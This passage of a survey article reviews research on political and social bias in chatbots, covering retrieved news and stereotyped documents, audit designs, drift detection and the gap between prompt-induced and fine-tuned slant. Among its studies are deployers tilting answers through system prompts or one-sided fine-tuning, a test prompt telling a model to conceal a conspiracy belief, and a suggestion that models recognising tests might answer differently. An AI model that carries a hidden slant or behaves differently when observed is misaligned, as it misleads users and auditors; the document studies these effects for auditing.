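| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |

All six models could identify which source had the better record, but Qwen3.5 27B hardly used that information. GPT-5.4 responded mainly to independent evidence, while GPT-6 Sol responded mainly to the sources' records, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

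Evidence on passage order is similarly mixed. Naphade found a small advantage for passages placed first, about 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, while *Lost at the End* (2026) reviews studies in which the direction of the effect varied by model family. Part of the advantage may come from the first passages being more relevant, since retrievers put the best match first. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), models relied most on the first passages in a ranked list, but that preference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the list.

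### Left, centre and right articles on the same event

These experiments mostly test which of two conflicting answers a model gives. Political articles on the same event can carry informational bias even when they don't contradict each other. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that bias a model passes on.

The dataset draws on AllSides, a site that rates the political leaning of news outlets and groups coverage of the same event from the left, centre and right. One question was written for each group of three articles, and the dataset keeps the 1,907 questions that each article could answer by itself. The articles are short excerpts, averaging 87 words.

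GPT-4o-mini answered each question three times, once from each article alone. Another model split these reference answers into about 71,400 atomic facts, short statements that a reader could check one at a time. About 47,000 were shared, meaning the answer from at least one other side made the same point. The rest came from only one side, and an automatic detector labelled about 5,200 of these as biased and 19,200 as neutral. A fact counts as biased if, compared with the other two accounts, including or stressing it could sway a reader.

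Each model under test then received all three articles and wrote a single answer, which the researchers scored in three ways:

Coverage = shared and neutral reference facts in the answer / all shared and neutral reference facts

BiasRatio = biased reference facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

Selective bias of a side = that side's biased facts in the answer / all that side's biased facts

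Suppose three articles on a minimum wage rise yield ten shared or neutral facts and five biased ones: two from the left, one from the centre and two from the right. A model's answer includes five of the shared or neutral facts, one biased fact from the left and both from the right, for a total of eight. Coverage is 5/10 = 0.50 and BiasRatio is 3/8 = 0.375. Selective bias is 1/2 = 0.50 for the left, 0/1 = 0 for the centre and 2/2 = 1 for the right.

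The table gives the results for four models on all 1,907 questions. Lai and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini but left it out of the ranking because it had generated the reference answers.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | Selective bias, left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
| TxGemma 9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
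| DeepSeek 7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |

The models passed on roughly half to three-fifths of each side's biased facts, so informational bias in the articles clearly reaches the answers. High scores on all three sides aren't necessarily unfair, because an answer that included every side's biased facts and attributed them would score 1 on each. Unequal scores are more worrying because they could mean the model favours one side's framing.

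### Does one side's framing get through more?

Lai and colleagues refer to "selective amplification" in their subtitle, and report that all four models passed on more biased facts from the right than from the centre. But the gaps are small, ranging from 0.9 points for Qwen2 to 3.1 for Llama 2, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for every model. For Llama 2, it runs from −1.3 to +7.5 points.

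The paper acknowledges this and calls the result a consistent tendency, not a significant effect in any one model. The agreement among the four models is weak evidence even for a tendency. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, and the models were not independent tests, because they answered the same questions and the researchers scored them against the same labels. The selective bias scores are also noisy. Each article yielded only about 0.9 biased facts on average, so a side's score on a single question is often 0 or 1.

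DeepSeek's gap between the right and the centre changed direction when the researchers generated the answers again. On the first 100 questions, it was +11.0 points in the main run but −10.1 and −6.1 in the repeats. Of the three models retested, only TxGemma favoured the right over the centre every time. On a subset of 500 questions, the centre had the highest of Qwen2's three scores, but it had the lowest when the researchers added one passage from the web.

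The pattern also differed in six newer or larger models, released in 2024 and 2025 and tested on the same 500 questions. Four of them passed on biased facts from the centre most often, and all six passed on those from the left least often. The gap between the left and the highest-scoring side ranged from 6 to 14 points.

That last result looks more like a political preference, but it could also be an effect of position, because the articles always appeared in the order left, centre, right. A model that made less use of whichever article came first would get the same scores. Until someone repeats the test with the articles shuffled, the scores can't establish that a model favours a side.

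A claim of "amplification" also requires a comparison with the unbiased facts. If a model repeats 60% of the biased facts in an article and 60% of the neutral ones, it is passing the bias on without strengthening it. Coverage allows a rough check. Llama 2 repeated biased facts somewhat more often than other facts (55% to 60% versus 48%), while TxGemma repeated them slightly less often (49% to 51% versus 54%). But Coverage combines all three sides and includes the shared facts, so it can't show whether a model used more of everything from one article.

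All these scores depend on a label that people apply inconsistently. Ten annotators judged 594 facts, with five judging each fact. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but about 0.29 by measures that account for how rarely they chose "biased". They all considered it biased to say that President Trump supports "anti-immigrant policies", but split two to three on "Mark Morgan expressed confidence". The detector agreed with the majority about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. It labelled a fact as biased if it scored above 0.30. Lowering that threshold to 0.25 would have labelled 1,731 more facts as biased, an increase of about a third. Some of the loaded wording may also come from GPT-4o-mini rather than the outlet, since the facts were taken from the model's answers.

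### Four attempted corrections

Lai and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. One prompt explained left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance, and the other was a short instruction to be neutral. For the fine-tuning, they built pairs of answers and marked the one with lower selective bias as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to score answers, then trains the original to get higher scores. The table shows the results on the 500-question subset.

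| Model and correction | Coverage | BiasRatio | Selective bias, left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Explanation of labels | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.590 | 0.526 | 0.552 |
| Neutrality instruction | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.589 | 0.553 | 0.586 |
| RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.623 |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.574 | 0.627 | 0.609 |
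| Qwen2 7B, none | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.598 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| Explanation of labels | 0.448 | 0.071 | 0.578 | 0.564 | 0.576 |
| Neutrality instruction | 0.428 | 0.067 | 0.620 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| DPO | 0.206 | 0.024 | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.655 |

Every correction lowered both BiasRatio and Coverage. DPO had by far the largest effect, cutting BiasRatio to a third of its original value in Llama 2 and a quarter in Qwen2, but it also lowered Coverage by 21.9 and 33.4 points. The prompts lowered Coverage by only one point in Llama 2, compared with 9 to 11 points in Qwen2. Most of the changes in selective bias are too small to separate from chance, since each score is uncertain by 5 to 6 points.

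Lai and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned to say less. A shorter answer can look less biased even if the model hasn't judged which facts are slanted. If the model in the invented example kept only four facts that all three articles report, coverage would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 and BiasRatio from 0.375 to zero. Biased facts by definition come from only one side, so an answer limited to the main points tends to omit them along with useful detail.

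But that can't be the whole explanation for DPO. Dropping biased facts should also have lowered selective bias, yet selective bias rose on all three sides in both models, even though the training was meant to reduce it. If the invented answer kept its three biased facts and shrank to four facts in total, BiasRatio would double to 0.75. The scores average over questions in different ways, which could explain some of the discrepancy but hardly a fall of two-thirds or more. The numbers would make more sense if unrelated statements had replaced the reference facts in the answers.

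Such dilution may already have affected the uncorrected models. Lai and colleagues attribute Llama 2's low BiasRatio to its producing fewer facts, but its answers averaged 125 words, compared with 94 for Qwen2. They report 20 to 24 facts per 100 words, which means Llama 2 produced more facts than Qwen2. Fewer of Llama 2's facts matched the reference answers. BiasRatio can therefore fall because an answer is shorter or padded, even if the model is no better at recognising one-sided facts.

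Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B passed on more of the biased facts from every side than the small models of the same generation did, and their Coverage was similar. The study included no model above 72 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the largest current chatbots would score.

### Stereotyped documents

Passages can also carry stereotypes about social groups. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested 16 models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Many of its questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, a model is told that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and is asked which of them was the secretary.

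The researchers scored these ambiguous questions as

Diff-Bias = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

A model that gave 30 stereotyped answers, 10 counter-stereotyped ones and 60 "unknown" answers would score 20. The documents came from a collection of 64,142 single sentences about gender, age, race and religion, some stating a stereotype and others its reverse. For each question, the retriever added ten of these sentences to the context. The table gives gender scores for five of the models.

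| Model | No documents | Stereotyped documents | Counter-stereotyped documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 10.0 | 24.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the gender score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the confidence intervals with and without documents did not overlap. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct showed almost no bias without documents, so testing a model that way can miss the bias that documents introduce. The paper says that counter-stereotyped documents lowered bias in every model, but in its table the scores of three rose slightly. The documents usually had much less influence when the question contained the answer.

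The result is more striking because the prompt called the documents "social impressions", warned that they might contain stereotypes and told the model to concentrate on the question. So the models weren't following an instruction to trust the documents, as models may have been in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Averaged over three models, bias rose sharply with the first three documents, then levelled off or fell after five, particularly when the collection was mixed or counter-stereotyped. The researchers suggest this is because later documents are less relevant. Their check gives this explanation only weak support, because average similarity to the question fell from 0.846 with three documents to 0.818 with thirty.

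The proportion of stereotyped documents in the collection had a steadier effect. As it fell from 100% to 50% to zero, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score fell from 24.0 to 15.4 to 10.2. Kim and colleagues found a similar, nearly linear relationship between an embedder's bias and the system's.

Corrections that worked without documents often failed with them. Prompting that replaced group names with placeholders cut Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score from 10.0 to 0.7 without documents, but only from 24.0 to 23.0 with stereotyped ones. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the stereotyped documents as a neutral summary lowered the score to 18.3. DPO lowered it only to 21.7, more than twice the 10.0 the model scored without documents, although the paper calls DPO a robust remedy.

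Few real searches would return ten sentences like "Girls are better at reading and boys are better at math", and ordinary text can reduce bias. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five longer passages per question, from either Wikipedia articles or a large collection of web pages. The model's overall score on a combination of three bias tests fell from 2.72 to about 2.3 with both collections. Bias decreased in nine of ten categories, all except socio-economic status. The two studies used different tests and scores, but the content of the documents probably explains much of the contrast, since an encyclopedia passage about a profession gives the model something to use other than a stereotype.

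The benefit disappeared when Parihar and Cheng told the model to reason step by step before answering. The score was then 2.77 without passages and 3.41 to 3.53 with them. They suggest that writing out its reasoning leads the model to justify stereotyped associations. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so the finding could matter in practice, but it comes from single runs, mainly with one small model. In Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's test, the reasoning model o4-mini was no more affected by stereotyped documents than most of the other models.

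## How auditors isolate the effect of each part

In the experiments on retrieved passages, researchers could replace one document and keep everything else the same. Someone auditing a deployed chatbot has much less control, because the company chooses the model, the prompt and the search engine and may change any of them without notice. An auditor can still learn which part causes a bias, but needs the right comparison and a scoring method that adds no bias.

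### Switching parts on and off

The most direct design is an ablation. The auditor asks the same questions many times with one part switched on and many times with it off, and keeps everything else the same. If the answers differ between the two conditions by more than repeated answers ordinarily vary, that part caused the difference.

Two parts require four conditions, because the effect of one may depend on the other. Suppose a deployer's prompt is either neutral or tilted to the right, and web search is either on or off. An auditor asks about the minimum wage in all four conditions and scores the slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right), with these invented results:

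| | No search | Search | Effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Tilted prompt | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Effect of tilted prompt | 0.7 | 0.9 | |

The tilted prompt moves answers to the right by 0.7 without search and 0.9 with it, an average of 0.8. Search moves them to the left by an average of 0.2. The prompt's effect is 0.2 larger with search, so the two interact. Auditors can't tell why from the four scores alone, but the tilted prompt may also change the search queries, so that the model finds more pages opposing a wage rise.

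Testing only one cell of this table would mislead an auditor. The neutral prompt without search would show a slight lean to the left (−0.2), but people using the finished product, with the tilted prompt and search, got answers well to the right (0.4). An auditor who tested only the finished product might blame its search results for that lean, although search moves the answers left. Comparing these two cells doesn't isolate the effect of either part, because the difference of 0.6 combines 0.7 from the prompt, −0.3 from search and 0.2 from their interaction.

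Each further part doubles the number of conditions. Adding memory makes eight, and comparing two models makes sixteen, and auditors must repeat the questions in each one. Most audits vary one or two parts and fix the rest, so their results hold only for the settings they fixed. The size of an effect also depends on the alternatives tested. Bućan and colleagues, for example, used extreme personas to get the 88% to 93% shares they reported. Some switches are also crude, such as the one in the Japanese voting experiment, which turned off all web search at once.

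### Developer interfaces and real accounts

Auditors can fill in all four cells most easily through a developer interface, or API, where they can write the system prompt, leave search off and send thousands of questions. But the configuration they test may differ from the chatbot that people use. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, points out that models reached through an API lack the safety filters, location detection, personalisation and web access of a consumer app. Auditors also may not know the app's real system prompt. An API test can therefore show that a given prompt changes a given model's answers, but it can't establish what answers voters got from ChatGPT.

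Tests in real users' accounts include whatever prompt, memory and search the company was using that day, even if nobody outside knows the details. They can also prove that a feature changes the answers if users can turn it on and off, as in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory. Users can't switch off the system prompt, however, so these tests can't separate its effect from everything else. They also depend on volunteers, and a company may update its model halfway through.

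### Scoring by questionnaire

Political questionnaires produce a score without anyone judging the answers, but the score can reflect the form of the test. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 randomly completed answer sheets to the Political Compass Test to work out how it calculates results. They found that random answers average out at the exact centre, so a model that fails to understand the questions can look moderate. A model that always chose the first option, "Strongly Disagree", would score 4.36 out of 10 towards authoritarian, regardless of the statements' content.

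The researchers presented the options in four arrangements and averaged the results to cancel any preference for a position or an answer letter. However, averaging moves a model with such a preference to the centre, where it again resembles a moderate. To distinguish it from an actual moderate, the researchers checked whether a model's individual answers pointed consistently in one direction, and found that those of the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, did not.

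Scores also changed when models wrote out an answer before choosing an option. Making a model always give its most likely answer can make it look more stable than it is, because its uncertainty then appears as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

### Scoring by people and by other models

Human raters can judge full answers like those users receive. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall and two colleagues at Stanford that covered 24 models and more than 10,000 Americans. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in the models' discussions of contentious topics, so the result is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. But the study measures perceived slant, and readers may see slant in an accurate account of evidence that favors one side.

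Human graders also disagree with one another. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), human graders comparing answers to opposing political requests agreed 85% of the time. Two different AI models agreed 92% of the time on a similar task. Most recent audits use a model as the judge because models are consistent and cost little.

Judge models that agree can still share an error. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) gave three judge models a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one to score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, respectively. The balanced answer should have scored about zero, but all three judges placed it to the left, so averaging their scores didn't remove the error. Seven of the eight models in the main study scored between 25 and 39, so a 15-point offset could account for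 a large part of their apparent lean, though not all of it.

The scale may be as much at fault as the judges. The score combines ten traits, and it appears to count "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative. An answer that weighs both sides would then score to the left because of how the scale is built. The check also used only one balanced answer, which may have leaned slightly left. Still, few audits run this simple test, and without it a reader can't tell what score a judge gives a neutral answer.

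### When the question carries the slant

The wording of test questions can introduce bias. Many audits use templates, such as "give me a description of [X]", filled in with a topic. Chalkidis compared this method with questions that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real users' messages. Each method produced 2,700 questions on six topics. The questions asked for information, an opinion or help with writing, and each question was meant to be neutral or to favour one side.

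GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 answered the questions, and three judge models scored each answer from −2 to +2 on a scale between two opposing positions. The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's average scores on some of the neutral questions. For climate and immigration, negative scores mean the answers favoured urgent climate action or more open immigration. For Ukraine, positive scores mean they favoured Ukraine.

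| Topic and request | Template | Written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate change, writing help | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine, information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine, opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Immigration, information | 0.00 | −0.02 |

An auditor using the templates would conclude that this model leans heavily towards climate action, while one using the other questions would find a mild lean at most. Chalkidis traces the gap mainly to the phrases that fill the templates. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that a response is needed, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" may suggest that the invasion was unjustified. Across all 18 combinations of topic and request, answers were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint for neutral templates and 0.07 for the questions written by Claude. Climate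 change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the methods.

When the questions took a side, the two methods differed by about as much, but in no consistent direction. The template's wording sometimes reinforced the user's supposed view and sometimes worked against it.

The lower figure may not be the model's true position. A single model wrote all the replacement questions, and the judges may also have erred, since Chalkidis checked them against one another but not against people. The judge models agreed least about Russia and Ukraine, and the Chinese one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed most from the other two.

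Another drawback of templates is that they look like tests. When asked which of three prompts a real person had most likely typed, human annotators chose the template 25% of the time and models chose it 16% of the time. A model that recognises a test might answer more cautiously than it would for a user, but the study didn't check whether this happens.

Leading questions distort an ablation less than they distort a comparison between a model and an absolute midpoint, where the slant stays in the result. If an auditor asks the same slanted question with the system prompt on and off, much of the slant affects both answers and cancels out when the auditor compares them.

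### Mirrored questions and Anthropic's evaluation

Auditors can also avoid defining a midpoint by asking for the same thing from opposing sides. For example, they could request one persuasive essay for a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare their quality. A gap between the two is evidence of unequal treatment, but auditors can't tell from the gap alone whether the weights, the prompt or the search results caused it. The design also misses some biases, because a model may write two equally good essays and still favour one side when a user asks what raising the minimum wage would do.

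Anthropic published an automated version in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The company also measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading and was also one of the models tested.

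| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Grok's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Claude.ai's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Claude.ai's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Llama's |

The last column makes the ranking hard to interpret. Claude had a prompt with instructions to be balanced on political topics and GPT-5 had no prompt, so the five or six points between them could come from the models, the prompt or both. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably influence the results. The published method includes no web search, so the scores are weak evidence of how balanced the answers are when they draw on news sites.

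The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs because that answer didn't engage with the request. Both are defensible readings of "even-handed".

Anthropic has since corrected the design's main weakness for its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the evaluation both without a system prompt and with the one used on Claude.ai, which makes it a proper on/off test of the prompt. Without a prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. With the prompt, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as other recent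 Claude models. But a model that scores 98% without a prompt has almost no room to improve, so the comparison can no longer show how much a neutrality instruction helps.

Later models scored higher still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5, and in October Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for all three 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, found no information on the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that score.

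The site ran its own test of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with 36 mirrored pairs, and a judge model from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This result is consistent with Anthropic's claim but can't confirm it, because even 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) extends mirrored questions from two versions to five. Each of its 100 topics has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

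The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is unbiased. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones.

Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. That could reflect a leftward tendency in the models, but only if the two sets of questions were equally provocative, which is hard to establish. On immigration, for example, the liberal question described children dying at the border, and the conservative one said the country was "being invaded".

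OpenAI left web search out of this evaluation because search involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. The results therefore belong in the no-search column of the prompt-and-search table, but their row is unknown because the company didn't specify whether the models had ChatGPT's system prompt.

In a separate analysis of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. The model presumably had the product's system prompt when it wrote them. The percentage is low partly because the total includes answers about subjects such as recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's upper limit would be about 0.17% of political answers,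 or one in 575. That is still low, but it depends on the same grader, and a grader given only the answer may not detect which facts are missing.

### Detecting unannounced changes

All these tests describe a chatbot at one point in time, but a company can edit the chatbot's system prompt the next day. In *Don't Change My View*, Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett propose asking a chatbot the same questions at intervals and testing whether its answers have changed more than chance would explain. They adapted a method other researchers had designed to detect whether someone had copied a company's secret system prompt.

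Suppose an auditor asks a model five political questions ten times each in May and again in July. An embedding model turns the 100 answers into vectors. The auditor averages the 50 vectors from each month and calculates the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 0.93. To test whether 0.93 is unusually low, the auditor takes the 20 answers to each question, randomly labels ten "May" and ten "July", and recalculates the similarity. After 1,000 such shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a similarity of 0.93 or less. If 8 did, p = 0.008, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the auditor concludes that the answers have changed.

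The researchers simulated changes by editing system prompts. In the political test, the edited prompts cast the model as a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief, and the questions were about politics in general. With GPT-4o, the method detected all 62 edited prompts and raised one false alarm in 38 comparisons where nothing had changed. With Claude Sonnet 4, it missed one edit and raised one false alarm. It made no errors in 50 comparisons using Grok 4's published prompt, although these tested only one edit, which gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook.

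The method is almost too sensitive. Earlier work found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger it. The similarity score doesn't indicate whether answers moved left, moved right or just became shorter, so someone still has to read or score the flagged answers to find out whether the change was political. An auditor who tests every week at a threshold of 0.05 should also expect two or three false alarms a year even if the company changes nothing.

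The test also cannot identify which part changed, because it uses only the answers. In the experiments, the researchers knew that the prompt was responsible because they had edited it and kept the model fixed. Outside the laboratory, new weights, a different search provider or a change to memory could shift the answers in the same way. With search on, the answers may shift even if the company changed nothing, because an election result or a new wage law would alter the pages the model reads.

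An alarm that an app's answers have changed is a reason to start an ablation. The auditor could repeat the questions in the app with search off, then send them to the same model through an API with a fixed prompt. If the API answers match earlier API answers but the app's answers don't match its earlier ones, the weights probably haven't changed and the app's prompt becomes a more likely cause. This works only if the auditor saved API answers before the change and the company hasn't given the app a different version of the model.

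## How bias from context differs from bias put in by fine-tuning

An auditor who traces a slant to the system prompt has found something that the deployer can delete in minutes. A slant in the weights takes longer to remove and can affect every product that uses the model. The answers themselves may look the same. The probability that a model gives the answer y is

p(y | x, c; w)

where x is the user's question, c is the rest of the context and w stands for the weights. A system prompt, a stored detail or a retrieved passage changes c, while fine-tuning changes w. Suppose that a model asked about a higher minimum wage begins with job losses in 40% of its answers and with higher pay in the other 60%. A deployer could raise the 40% to 70% with a prompt that takes an employer's viewpoint, or by fine-tuning the model on answers that employers wrote. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell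 which method the deployer had used.

### Speed, cost and reach

A prompt takes effect as soon as the deployer saves it, while fine-tuning needs examples, a training run and usually some tests before release. The model has to process the prompt again for every answer, so a long prompt uses computing power and room in the context each time, as *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) points out. Fine-tuning takes more computing power at the start but adds nothing to later requests. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), standard methods need a separate training run for each new body of text, which is too slow for live use. Companies therefore put facts about a user or today's news in the context.

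Deleting a prompt restores the model's earlier behaviour in new conversations, because the weights never changed. Undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights, which the developer normally has but someone who received only the finished model does not. A deployer's prompt also affects only that deployer's product, while a bias in the developer's weights reaches every deployer that builds on them, including those who ask for neutral answers.

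Fine-tuning changes the weights, which influence every word of a long conversation, whereas a prompt competes with more and more other text as the conversation grows. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prompt much shorter than the task has little effect on the later part of the output. But its theorems also predict that a very long prompt will usually make a model ignore the question. Deployed chatbots with long prompts don't do that, so the theorems are only a loose guide to trained models.

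Some evidence suggests that leanings in the weights last. Khetan and Khetan scored models at four stages of a role play, and no model's political score moved by more than 8.5 points overall on a 200-point scale. The test covered default leanings, so it can't show whether a slant from a prompt would fade faster.

Outsiders can find a slant in a published prompt by reading it, which nobody can do with a model's billions of weights. A deployer can also target a slant more precisely with a prompt, for example by limiting it to one topic, whereas fine-tuning on one topic often changes answers on others.

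### What a prompt can change inside the model

Language models process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information to each word from the words before it, and the weights determine how much comes from each. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows how a prefix (anything that comes before the user's words) affects this process. It covers both ordinary text and soft prompts, which are vectors optimised by training that need not match any word.

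Within one layer, the effect of a prefix is

new attention to a word = (1 − a) × old attention to that word

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × v

Here a is the share of attention that the prefix takes, and v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. Suppose a word gets 60% of its information from "wage", 30% from "jobs" and 10% from the rest of the question. If a prefix takes half the attention, these shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%. The word still gets twice as much from "wage" as from "jobs". No prefix can change that ratio; it can only push the layer's output towards v. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the ratio, so it could make the word get more from "jobs" than from "wage".

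The result assumes that the layer receives the same content with and without the prefix, which is strictly true only of the first layer. Later layers receive outputs that the prefix has already shifted, so their attention to the user's words can change. Petrov and colleagues argue that a prefix can still change a model in fewer ways than fine-tuning can. They derived this for two attention layers without several standard components, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

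They also tested the theory on small models that worked with lists of digits.

| Tasks the model had learned | New task | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | Fine-tuning | 85% |
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | Prefix | 0% |
| Sort upwards, sort downwards, add 1, add 2 | Sort downwards every time | Prefix | 90% |
| The same four | Sort upwards, then add 1 | Prefix | 93% |
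| The same four | Count how often each digit occurs | Prefix | 0–1% |
| The same four | Count how often each digit occurs | Small change to the weights | 92% |

A prefix could select a skill the model already had, or combine two of them, but it couldn't supply a missing one. The prefix's size was not the reason, because the weight change in the last row had exactly as many adjustable numbers as a prefix that scored 0%.

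In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by treating a prompt as evidence about what kind of text will follow. They trained small models on flips of coins with every possible bias. With an optimised soft prompt, the models could predict flips of a coin with a 20% chance of heads about as well as possible. No prompt achieved this for a coin that might have either a 20% or an 80% chance, because more evidence narrows the model's estimate to a single value. Fine-tuning could overcome this limit.

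These limits offer little protection against a partisan system prompt. Pre-training text includes many articles by socialists, libertarians and nationalists, so the model can already write like any of them, and the prompt only has to select which one. This is consistent with the large shifts that Bućan and colleagues produced with personas of at most 250 words. A prompt might work less well for a party founded last month, but the deployer could paste in the party's programme, and models are good at using text in their context.

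Later proofs about the power of prefixes don't contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* shows that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function, given suitable weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a related result for a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. Their prompts are specially constructed vectors that nobody could type. For ordinary text, Yu and colleagues prove that some sets of questions have so many possible combinations of answers that prompts of practical length can't make any one model produce them all, though a political slant requires only one fairly predictable combination.

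### Fine-tuning a model towards one side

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 34,434 passages from left-leaning magazines, books and synthetic answers, and another on 31,848 passages from right-leaning ones. The left-leaning data came to 7.6 million tokens (the word pieces that models read) and the right-leaning data to 6.8 million, and he trained each version on its data twice. On 11 political tests, both versions moved towards the intended side. Rozado calls the computing power modest but doesn't give its cost.

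Much less data is enough to bias a model. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions about a single topic, with answers from one political side. For Llama, they used two data-centre graphics cards. On a scale from −1 (all answers left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), some of GPT-3.5's shifts after right-wing training came close to the maximum of 2. The effect also spread to other topics. For example, training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science.

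Fine-tuning on just 100 examples shifted answers across topics, and so did fine-tuning on a set in which only 2% of the examples were political. GPT-4 wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it might have been recognising its own phrasing, but Chen and colleagues found high agreement between its judgements and those of people and two other models. *PoliTune* (2024) also reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B moved towards the side of their training data.

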